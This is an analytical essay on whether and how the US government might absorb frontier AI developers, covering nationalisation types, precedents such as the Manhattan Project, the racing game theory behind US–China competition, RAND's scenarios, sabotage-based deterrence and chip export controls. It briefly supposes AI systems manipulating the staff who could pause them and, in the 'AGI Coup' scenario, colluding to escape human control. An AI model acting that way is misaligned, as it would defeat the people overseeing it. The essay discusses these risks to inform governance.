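People often lump four kinds of state absorption together as "nationalisation". One would be emergency orders that officials kept renewing.

Nationalisation in the strict sense transfers a company's ownership to the state. In soft nationalisation, the state gains control through contracts, orders and rules while the shares stay in private hands. In a centralised project, the state combines the most advanced development in one organisation that it directs, and may hire private contractors to do the work. In a rescue, the state takes over developers that have run out of money so their work can continue.

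Some writers use "nationalisation" more loosely. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts equity stakes as soft nationalisation. But a non-voting 5 per cent stake leaves every decision with the company.

### Who decides?

To tell these arrangements apart, it helps to ask who hires and dismisses the staff, who can halt the training or use of a model, who decides which customers get it, and who keeps the profit.

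| Arrangement | Hiring | Halting | Deployment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation at arm's length | Company | Company, or officials in an emergency | Company, within the law | Shareholders, after tax |
| Soft nationalisation | Company, perhaps only from people with security clearance | Officials as well as the company | Officials, for the strongest models | Mostly shareholders |
| Nationalisation | Managers the state appoints | State | State | State |
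| Centralised project | Project leaders or their contractors | State | State | State, after contractors' fees |
| Rescue of failed companies | Public agency | Public agency | Public agency | Public, if there is any |

Control over halting and deployment matters most in judging whether a government has absorbed a developer. A government that can stop any release has gone a long way towards absorption, even if it takes none of the developer's profit. Taking half the profit without being able to stop a release isn't absorption. The test doesn't distinguish a rescue from an ordinary nationalisation, because they differ in what the state pays and why. It also doesn't show how many developers remain, which determines whether a project is centralised.

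On this test, the United States is still close to arm's-length regulation. Developers hire their own staff, release their own models and keep their after-tax profits. No federal law gives an official a specific power to halt a dangerous model, although the FRONTIER Act would create that power.

### The argument that absorption is coming

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected it to look more like a defence contract or joint venture than a purchase of the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a similar idea from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In 2024 the commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.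 The reasoning behind such predictions runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI will decide which states are powerful.
2. No state leaves that kind of power in private hands.
3. The state has the means to take it over.
4. Weaker controls would not be enough.
5. The state will therefore take over AI development.

The best objection to the claim about national power is that a lead in AI may not last. Open models have been catching up within months, and an army with a slightly older model could beat one with the newest model by using it better. A lead of a few months would matter much more if the leading system could rapidly improve itself, or could disable a rival's defences before the rival caught up.

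The claim about private hands is too strong. Private companies build America's fighter jets, submarines and many of its rockets, and contractors run its nuclear weapons laboratories. The government insists on deciding who may use these weapons without owning every company that makes them. *The battle for AI sovereignty*, from ECAEF, a free-market think tank in Liechtenstein, makes the narrower claim that governments will not accept private autonomy where AI affects military power and national security. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits this narrower claim, which gives a state a reason to control military uses of AI but much less reason to take over a model with civilian uses, such as helping people with their tax returns.

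Whether the US government could take over AI developers depends partly on the law. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could nationalise developers by law, but the Constitution would require compensation. If Anthropic were worth $1.75 trillion, buying it alone would cost about a third of a year's federal revenue. The Defense Production Act is an uncertain substitute for such a law. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concludes that the Act's reach depends on what officials demand.

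In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026) replies that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law, so the current wording of the act matters less. That is right if Congress agrees there is an emergency, but less convincing if a president acts alone, as Truman found. Governments outside the United States and China may lack the means altogether. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* casts doubt on whether most other countries can achieve much control, because they depend on American software and cloud services.

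### Would weaker controls be enough?

People who expect soft nationalisation argue that a government can get what it wants from AI without taking over developers. It can use contracts to get models for its armed forces, security rules to guard against theft, and export controls to keep the technology from its enemies. If one measure fails, officials can add another, and each is politically easier than seizing companies with millions of shareholders. Ownership would bring lawsuits and the job of running a business, while adding little control that officials want.

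This argument works best when a developer can do what officials ask, and it might not be able to. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that without government help, a developer may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing its weights. But a government can supply guards and counter-intelligence without owning the developer. Racing between developers is harder to deal with by contract, but a law that bound them all could slow it without changing who owns them.

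The need to pool chips is the clearest case for state action stronger than ordinary regulation. If officials decided that a single training run needed the chips of three competing companies, ordinary regulation would not bring them together. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act might, since it lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. A government project with first claim on compute could leave other developers unable to train leading models, even without a ban. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the act would allow this in practice.

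So soft nationalisation can turn into absorption. The argument for soft nationalisation gives strong reason to doubt that the state will buy the developers, but much weaker reason to doubt that officials will end up deciding what the strongest models are used for.

The prediction also requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should put absorption by this route at about 24 per cent. Futurism quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Altman has a stake in the question, since he would lose a great deal of power if it happened, but his opinion is consistent with that estimate.

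### Three American precedents

Advocates of a state project usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US government's wartime control of the railways and its regulation of the telephone company AT&T are just as relevant, because private shareholders already owned the companies involved.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Railways, 1917–20 | AT&T, 1934–84 |
|---|---|---|---|
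| Hiring | Army and its contractors | Federal managers, who kept most of the companies' staff | AT&T |
| Halting | Army and president | Railroad Administration | AT&T, which needed permission to end long-distance services |
| Deployment | President | Railroad Administration | AT&T, which needed permission for new long-distance lines |
| Profit | Contractors took fees | Owners received a guaranteed payment | Shareholders, up to a permitted return |

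The army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, but companies and universities did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly to avoid accusations of war profiteering. The University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The project was centralised, but the state had no atomic bomb industry to nationalise.

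The federal government took control of the railways only after weaker measures had failed. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, railway executives set up a committee to coordinate trains voluntarily. By the end of the year, freight cars had piled up near the Atlantic ports. Officials had marked so many shipments as urgent that railway workers could no longer use the label to decide which to move first. President Wilson took over the railways in December, using a power Congress had granted in 1916. The owners kept their shares and received payments based on average earnings over three earlier years. Congress returned the lines in March 1920, after the Treasury had lost more than $1 billion.

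Priority orders under the Defense Production Act could have the same problem if every agency claimed that its AI work was urgent. The railways also show that a state can absorb an industry temporarily and then hand it back. Returning the railways was easier because the tracks and staff were still there in 1920 and the owners knew how to run trains. After 26 months of secret government work, an AI developer might find that its customers had left and its models were out of date.

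AT&T was a private monopoly under close supervision. The federal government took over the whole telephone system for a year from August 1918 and then returned it. From 1934 the Federal Communications Commission regulated AT&T's long-distance and international services, while most states set local telephone rates. AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor under this system, so heavy regulation didn't prevent important discoveries, but it did protect the company from competitors. In 1955, for example, the commission sided with AT&T against the makers of the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to give the speaker privacy. A court overturned the decision the following year.

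These cases differ from AI most obviously in cost. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or about 0.9 per cent of one year's American output. That is roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than Anthropic's annual revenue as of May 2026. By July 2026 the large technology companies had spent more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure, or about 3 per cent of a year's output. A state could afford to build something comparable, but it would be one of the largest items in its budget. Taking over the railways cost much less at the start, because the government rented what the companies had already built.

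Recruiting and keeping talent would be harder than it was in any of the three cases. Many Manhattan Project scientists were refugees from fascism, and in wartime they had strong reasons to join and few better offers. When railway workers resigned, the government still had the track. An AI researcher can move to another developer or another country, and may already be rich enough not to work. The Manhattan Project suggests a partial solution, since a government that hires through contractors can offer more than civil-service salaries.

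AI developers are already privately owned, which makes them more like AT&T and the railways than the Manhattan Project. They have shareholders, lenders and customers all over the world, whereas AT&T and the railways had shareholders and customers at home. A government that absorbed AI developers would have to serve their customers, hand them to someone else or cut them off. The army didn't face this choice in the Manhattan Project because no businesses were already using plutonium.

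After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb project's plants, laboratories and staff. *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an essay in The Hill, cites the commission as a reason not to nationalise AI. According to a summary by OODA Loop, a technology news site, the essay argues that the commission favoured weapons over civilian electricity, which could otherwise have become almost free. The commission did put weapons first, and a state AI project might do the same. But Congress allowed private companies to own reactors from 1954, and nuclear electricity still never came close to being free, so state ownership can't be the whole explanation.

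### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has an AI programme, for which the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. Under the order, the Department of Energy is building a platform that combines federal scientific data, AI models and the national laboratories' supercomputers, for scientists to use on problems such as fusion energy and critical materials. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the programme aims to double scientific productivity within a decade.

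The programme has grown quickly. In July, Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reported that agencies had committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297 projects. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

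Much of the Genesis Mission's computing comes from private companies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 companies have pledged AI tools and compute credits worth $2.4 billion, including pledges from the chipmakers Nvidia ($1 billion) and AMD ($500 million) and from OpenAI ($200 million). Beaumont (2025), in *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, reports that the mission would use private supercomputers alongside those of the national laboratories.

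Genesis gives the state none of the four powers over a private developer, so the Department of Energy can't appoint OpenAI's managers, halt its models, choose its customers or keep its profits. The order directs the department to write partnership agreements and rules on who owns inventions, as a government would if it expected companies to remain independent. Genesis is a public research programme that depends on private AI. It could make absorption easier later by giving federal scientists experience and a secure place to run large models. But it could also make absorption less attractive, because agencies that get what they need by agreement have less reason to take over the developers.

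### What a centralised project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse examines what would happen if the US government went much further and brought AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. Instead she proposes seven safeguards, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance:

- channels that carry warnings quickly to the project's leaders
- rules for pausing work
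- a board whose decisions bind the project
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the risks
- a division that tracks rivals and prepares for diplomatic crises
- research on how to verify an international agreement to limit AI
- limits on how far AI systems may automate the project's own research

Warnings would start with the technical staff. They would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance, and after each large increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which sends the US president intelligence about imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their managers about safety could take the dispute to an independent panel, where a representative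 would speak for them to keep them anonymous.

Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the request and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee who requested the pause would then have to justify it, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could order a halt too, but the board would have the final say on restarting. Giving all technical staff this power would make sabotage easier, but Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk because a dangerous model might leave no time for a committee to meet.

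The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would have to give it legal authority. The technical teams would have to present a safety case before a model's initial training, before its later training, before staff used it and before it gained access to new systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The board would need a supermajority to let the work continue.

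For comparison, US nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make an equally rigorous case for models much more advanced than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the most likely reason for starting the project. A president who centralised AI development to beat China would be under great pressure not to stop. If the president could also dismiss board members at will, the board could check the president only for as long as the president allowed it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan for internal power grabs, which are a greater danger when a few officials control the only leading system.

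### Would one project be safer than several?

The main safety argument for centralising AI development is that it would end racing between domestic developers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a less careful competitor gets ahead. A single project could keep one set of limits without worrying about domestic competitors. It would also have fewer sites to protect from theft.

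A simple calculation shows what this advantage is worth. Suppose *n* developers each have an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One project with a chance *q* is safer than all of them together if

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 4.9 per cent. A state project that replaced them could be more than four times as dangerous as any one company and still reduce the total risk.

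But the developers' risks aren't independent. The developers use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they may share the same blind spots. If they would all fail in the same circumstances, five developers are no more dangerous than one, and the state's project would be an improvement only if its risk were below 1 per cent.

Suppose foreign developers add a 4 per cent risk of their own, making the total about 8.7 per cent. If a state project cut the domestic risk from 4.9 to 2 per cent but frightened other countries into hurrying, so that the foreign risk rose to 8 per cent, the total would rise to 9.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but they illustrate how a state project could make domestic development safer and still increase the total risk if it alarmed other countries.

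Centralising also removes a way of finding mistakes. Rival developers test each other's public models, and staff who think one company is reckless can resign and join another. Secrecy would end much of this. The case for a single project is therefore strongest if the main danger comes from competition between companies, and weakest if it comes from a technical problem nobody has noticed. I don't think anyone knows which danger is greater, so there is reason to try shared legal limits before merging the developers.

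### The debate in 2026

In the most radical proposal, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that a few oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. Many readers thought he wanted a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) replies that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French companies that received large payments when France nationalised them in the 1980s. He sees nationalisation as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

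The act is a poor tool for this because it no longer lets the government seize property, even with payment. Ackerman also describes Anthropic's draft bill as allowing a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, but that figure is a threshold for emergency federal action. A developer whose model killed ten people could still face lawsuits under other laws.

His argument is stronger when he points to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and continues to work on AI. If Hubinger is even roughly right, it is hard to defend letting private companies decide whether to build such systems. But the estimate is also a reason to stop building them, whoever owns them.

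Socialists disagree about nationalising AI. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair, and that there is a strong case for taking more than the half share Bernie Sanders wants. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) answers that AI is a tool for cheapening labour and concentrating power, so a new owner would change nothing. In Marx's terms, it denies that this productive force can be separated from the relations of production around it. That goes too far, since a public owner could refuse to sell AI for replacing workers, though a treasury that relied on the income might not.

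Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the government should rescue the two companies by nationalizing them if they collapse. They argue that the companies may never make a lasting profit because leading models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. In the earlier *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they agreed with Senator Sanders about the danger of concentrated power but rejected his remedy.

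Each AI company would be split in two. National laboratories would develop the models under the supervision of Congress, which already manages about $200 billion a year in research spending. The data centres would become local or regional utilities with regulated charges. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil-service pay or leave.

In a rescue, the state would owe shareholders little or no compensation, because shares in a bankrupt company are worth little or nothing. Only then could Ackerman lawfully get most of what he wants. But the state would acquire the developers just when their best staff had the most reason to leave, and it would still have to pay for training models. If free models had driven the companies out of business, the public might reasonably ask why it needed to buy another. Schneier and Sanders could answer that most of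 the free competitors are Chinese, or that a public model needn't serve advertisers. So far, investors are still backing the companies. In November the Associated Press reported that Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering on record.

Thierer opposes every version. He argues that officials, rather than customers, would choose winners, that companies would compete for political favour, and that America would lose the private investment that put it ahead. He draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry come to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American air fares and routes, and concluded that it had to be abolished. The Hush-A-Phone case supports Thierer's argument, as does his more recent example of the Trump administration using its golden share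 in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

Thierer's history is selective, however. He credits the internet to entrepreneurs who needed nobody's permission, but the Pentagon paid for the network it grew out of. His examples of capture mostly involve regulated private companies, so they count as much against close regulation as against state ownership.

David Sacks is more worried about what the state would do with AI than about lost innovation. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes his warning that a "Central Government AI" could rewrite history and enforce ideological conformity. Sacks blames the chief executives of AI developers for the popularity of nationalisation, because they talked up the dangers of AI and said too little about its benefits.

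His fear applies to any arrangement in which officials control deployment, including soft nationalisation, but much less to a state model that competes with private ones. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacks the journalist Ezra Klein's proposal for such a model, a "public option" for AI. Citizens who distrusted the government's model could use another, so a public option would not absorb private AI development as long as the state left its competitors alone.

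### Signs that absorption has begun

The four decisions also suggest what to watch for. Each has lesser events that people could easily mistake for a takeover.

| Decision | Sign of absorption | Weaker event that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Officials must approve a developer's chief executive or everyone who works on its best models | Some staff get security clearances for a defence contract |
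| Halting | Developers need permission for each large training run, or officials keep renewing orders against one generation of models after another | Officials suspend one model for 45 days |
| Deployment | The law reserves the strongest models for the government | A developer gives officials early access for 30 days |
| Profit | Congress caps developers' returns or pays the owners a fixed sum, as it paid the railways | The government accepts a small stake without a vote |

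Control over chips would be an especially strong sign that the government was taking over AI development. If the president gave one federal project first claim on the newest chips, other developers would fall behind even if they kept all their current legal rights. Heavy federal spending would be another sign. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of national output, and the same share would now be roughly $130 billion. Agencies have committed about $5 billion to Genesis.

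Some of the evidence that a government was taking over AI development might be hard to see. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A similar drop in publications would be harder to interpret today, because AI developers already keep much of their best work secret for commercial reasons.

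## Rivalry between states

Many officials and AI executives now reason about AGI much as Flyorov did about the bomb:

1. The state that leads in advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. It can keep its lead long enough to use it.
3. A state that restrains its own developers gives up the lead.
4. Rival states will not restrain theirs.
5. A state should therefore race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as basing most decisions about AI on the goal of reaching AGI first. They argue that racing is against a state's own interest, so their case doesn't rely on governments caring about the rest of the world.

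### Would a lead be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, by which he meant one large enough for complete world domination. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can destroy a rival's cities even if its own AI is years out of date, so to gain such an advantage, the country leading in AI would have to be able to find the submarines or shoot down the missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think advanced AI might make both possible. They also describe a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. The victim would be badly hurt but could still threaten nuclear retaliation.

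A state might also need a very large lead in AI to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine ranking AI systems by level of capability. A state with a level 30 system might be able to dominate one with a level 15 system but not one with a level 29 system. Armies also need large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a country can't build factories as fast as it can copy software.

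Being first matters even less if the main gains come from using AI widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it spread machine tools and engineering skills through its whole economy, while Germany led in the new chemical industry. Suppose the newest AI model raises output by 30 per cent wherever companies use it, and a year-old model raises it by 20 per cent. A country that uses the newest model in a quarter of its economy gains 7.5 per cent, less than the 10 per cent gained by a country that uses the older one in half its economy.

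A RAND model compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have. In some simulations, leading AI speeds up further AI progress and the gap becomes irreversible. In others, wide deployment brings in money for more investment, and that advantage compounds instead. Ding's history weakens the claim that being first decides economic power, but it is less relevant to a weapon that has to work only once.

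### Could the leader keep its lead?

Open models trail the best public ones by months, and espionage could close the gap faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a security scale from 1 to 5, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, without stealing anything from the developer's computers.

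Falling costs also help states that are behind in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of running a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may speed up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a tenfold acceleration that would fit a decade of progress into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The follower would reach the same acceleration three months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly, before anyone had time to study the AI system. If the leader couldn't control the system, it would gain no strategic advantage from it.

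### Does restraint forfeit the lead?

The cost of restraining AI depends on what the state restrains. A 30-day review before release need not delay research, because the developer can work on its next model in the meantime. Giving up autonomous AI altogether would cost far more. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents do much of the research. On average, forgoing the agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. A modest reduction in the chance of a global catastrophe could justify even a cost this large.

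The weakest premise is that rivals will race whatever happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. They cited low government investment, researchers who moved freely between countries, and leading models that anyone could download, as well as research that found no good evidence that China was pursuing such a race. Some of this evidence is out of date, since the US government now has a task force on superintelligence and a $5 billion science programme, but Chinese developers still publish their best models.

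A state's belief that it is in a race can also start one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought the first state to get AGI would have the advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A rival that saw this response would have good reason to hurry. Sarah Kreps, however, argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

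### A game with two states

In a simple game, two states each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. The outcome depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. The payoffs below come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, with state A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races in either case, and so does B. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with 1 each although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

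If the risk of an accident cuts the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race still prefers 1 to 0. The outcome depends on trust. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint yields 3*q* on average and racing yields 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one half.

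Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone only to 3, mainly because they doubt that the winner would dominate. That isn't quite enough to favour restraint, because a state would gain nothing by holding back against a restrained rival and would lose 1 by holding back against a racing one. It should therefore hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too.

The chance of an accident needed to make racing alone worth less than 3 depends on how bad the accident would be. If an accident is worth 0, no worse than losing, the chance must exceed 25 per cent. If it is worth −16, a chance above 5 per cent is enough. Two governments that agree about the odds of a disaster could still disagree about racing because one of them fears defeat more.

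Verification can replace some of the missing trust. Suppose both states promise restraint, and inspectors have a chance *v* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too, which leaves both with 1. If racing alone pays *r*, keeping the promise is better when

3*q* + *v*(1 − *q*) > [*r*(1 − *v*) + *v*]*q* + (1 − *q*)

The table shows how confident a state must be that its rival will keep the promise.

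| Chance of catching a cheat | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 4 | Confidence needed if it pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No confidence is enough | 50% |
| 20% | No confidence is enough | 40% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

Leaders who already think racing is dangerous need inspectors mainly for reassurance, and even mediocre inspection helps, but those who see a prize worth 4 need inspectors who would catch a cheat more than a third of the time. Research on the risks of AI can therefore make a treaty easier to verify by lowering the standard inspectors have to meet.

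This hopeful result assumes that a state can avoid the danger by holding back. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, describes a model by Tan in which it can't, because an accident hurts the leader and the follower equally. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *S* the follower's share of it, *π* the chance that the AI is safe, *D* the damage an accident does to each side, and *I* the leader's cost. Then

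Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The leader and the follower face the same expected damage, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. With a prize of 300, a follower's share of 20 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of safety, damage of 1,000 and a cost of 100, the leader expects to lose 108 and the follower 152. Each would rather lead, even though both would be better off if nobody built the system. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "Suicide Region". More fear of accidents doesn't help here unless it persuades both sides to stop together.

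*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, with similarly mixed results. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons or the option of striking first make this worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the games include risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems.

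### Eight futures from RAND

Games with two choices leave out most possible outcomes. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted the scenarios from existing research, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, and revised them. They chose the futures that would matter most and did not claim these were the most likely.

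Two things separate the scenarios: whether one actor or several develop AGI, and whose power grows as a result.

| Whose power grows | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| United States | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AGI quickly and deny chips to rivals | *The New '90s*: Washington controls development and stays more than a year ahead |
| US adversaries, mainly China | *Cold War 2*: China draws level and both sides arm | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI helps China to watch its citizens and win partners abroad |
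| Neither | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and small states all have it | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems work together and escape human control |
| Nobody, because development stops | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers quietly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and takes military risks |

Two scenarios favour the United States and two favour its adversaries, but this does not show how likely each outcome is, because Pavel and colleagues deliberately filled every cell of the table. It is also hard to accept their conclusion that the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor, since each kind of outcome appears in both the centralised and decentralised columns. The outcomes depend more on other assumptions, such as whether export controls succeed, whether AI helps attackers more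 than defenders, and whether anyone can control the systems.

In *Cold War 2*, the two powers end up roughly equal, which counts as a gain for China because the United States has lost its edge. A government that judges success by relative power could regard losing its edge as a defeat even if its citizens were much richer. In *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, a US lead causes the crisis. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, when economic pressure made war seem better than decline. The race argument leaves out this danger because it treats a larger lead as safer.

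Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees were mostly AI experts, which may explain why other countries appear mainly as allies, customers or places to fight over. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) observes that AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China has received less rigorous attention than the technology itself.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers would sabotage any rival's project that came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If the project succeeded, its owner could dominate everyone else, and if the owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to pursue such a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,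 by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

A state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then secretly corrupting a rival's training runs or making its chips fail more often. It would then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough. A developer could try to build underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and could itself be sabotaged.

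They think the stand-off would last only if states agreed on what each step of the ladder meant, kept chips away from terrorists, built data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them. An AI could check a data centre's code for the inspectors and report only whether the centre was training a forbidden model, so no human would see the owner's secrets.

Dangerous AI projects are hard to detect, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs red lines that outsiders can monitor. A missile launch is obvious, but a data centre training a superintelligence looks from outside like one answering customers' questions. As an invented example, suppose one of 50 large data centres holds a dangerous project, and spies have a 90 per cent chance of flagging it but also flag 5 per cent of the harmless centres. They would flag about 3.4 data centres on average, and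 only 27 per cent of those flagged would be dangerous. False alarms are bound to be common when most data centres are harmless.

Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for rival governments to get in. Spying and cyberattacks might stop working as AI helps developers fix their software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would then rest on missiles alone, and that a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war. They add that sabotaging data centres doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so the stand-off would probably be temporary.

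Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that an unrestrained race also risks war, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they can't tell which risk is greater. But Hendrycks and colleagues go too far in saying that the stand-off they describe already exists. Deterrence works only if leaders know about the threat and believe it, and American developers have kept building enormous data centres above ground, which suggests that they don't expect an attack.

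### Chip controls and Washington's share of sales

An export control slows a rival without damaging anything the rival owns. The US Commerce Department began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chips help determine how good a model a country can train and how many copies it can run, so the controls could matter even if using AI widely turns out to be more important than developing it first.

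The policy has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the American chipmaker Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed the decision three months later. Nvidia and its rival AMD then agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. By late 2025 Nvidia also had permission to sell the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers.

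The US government's share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China is 25 per cent. Trump initially asked for half, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offered 15 per cent, and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang described the negotiation to two House committees on 1 December 2026 (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Jensen Huang's closed-door interview with House committees*).

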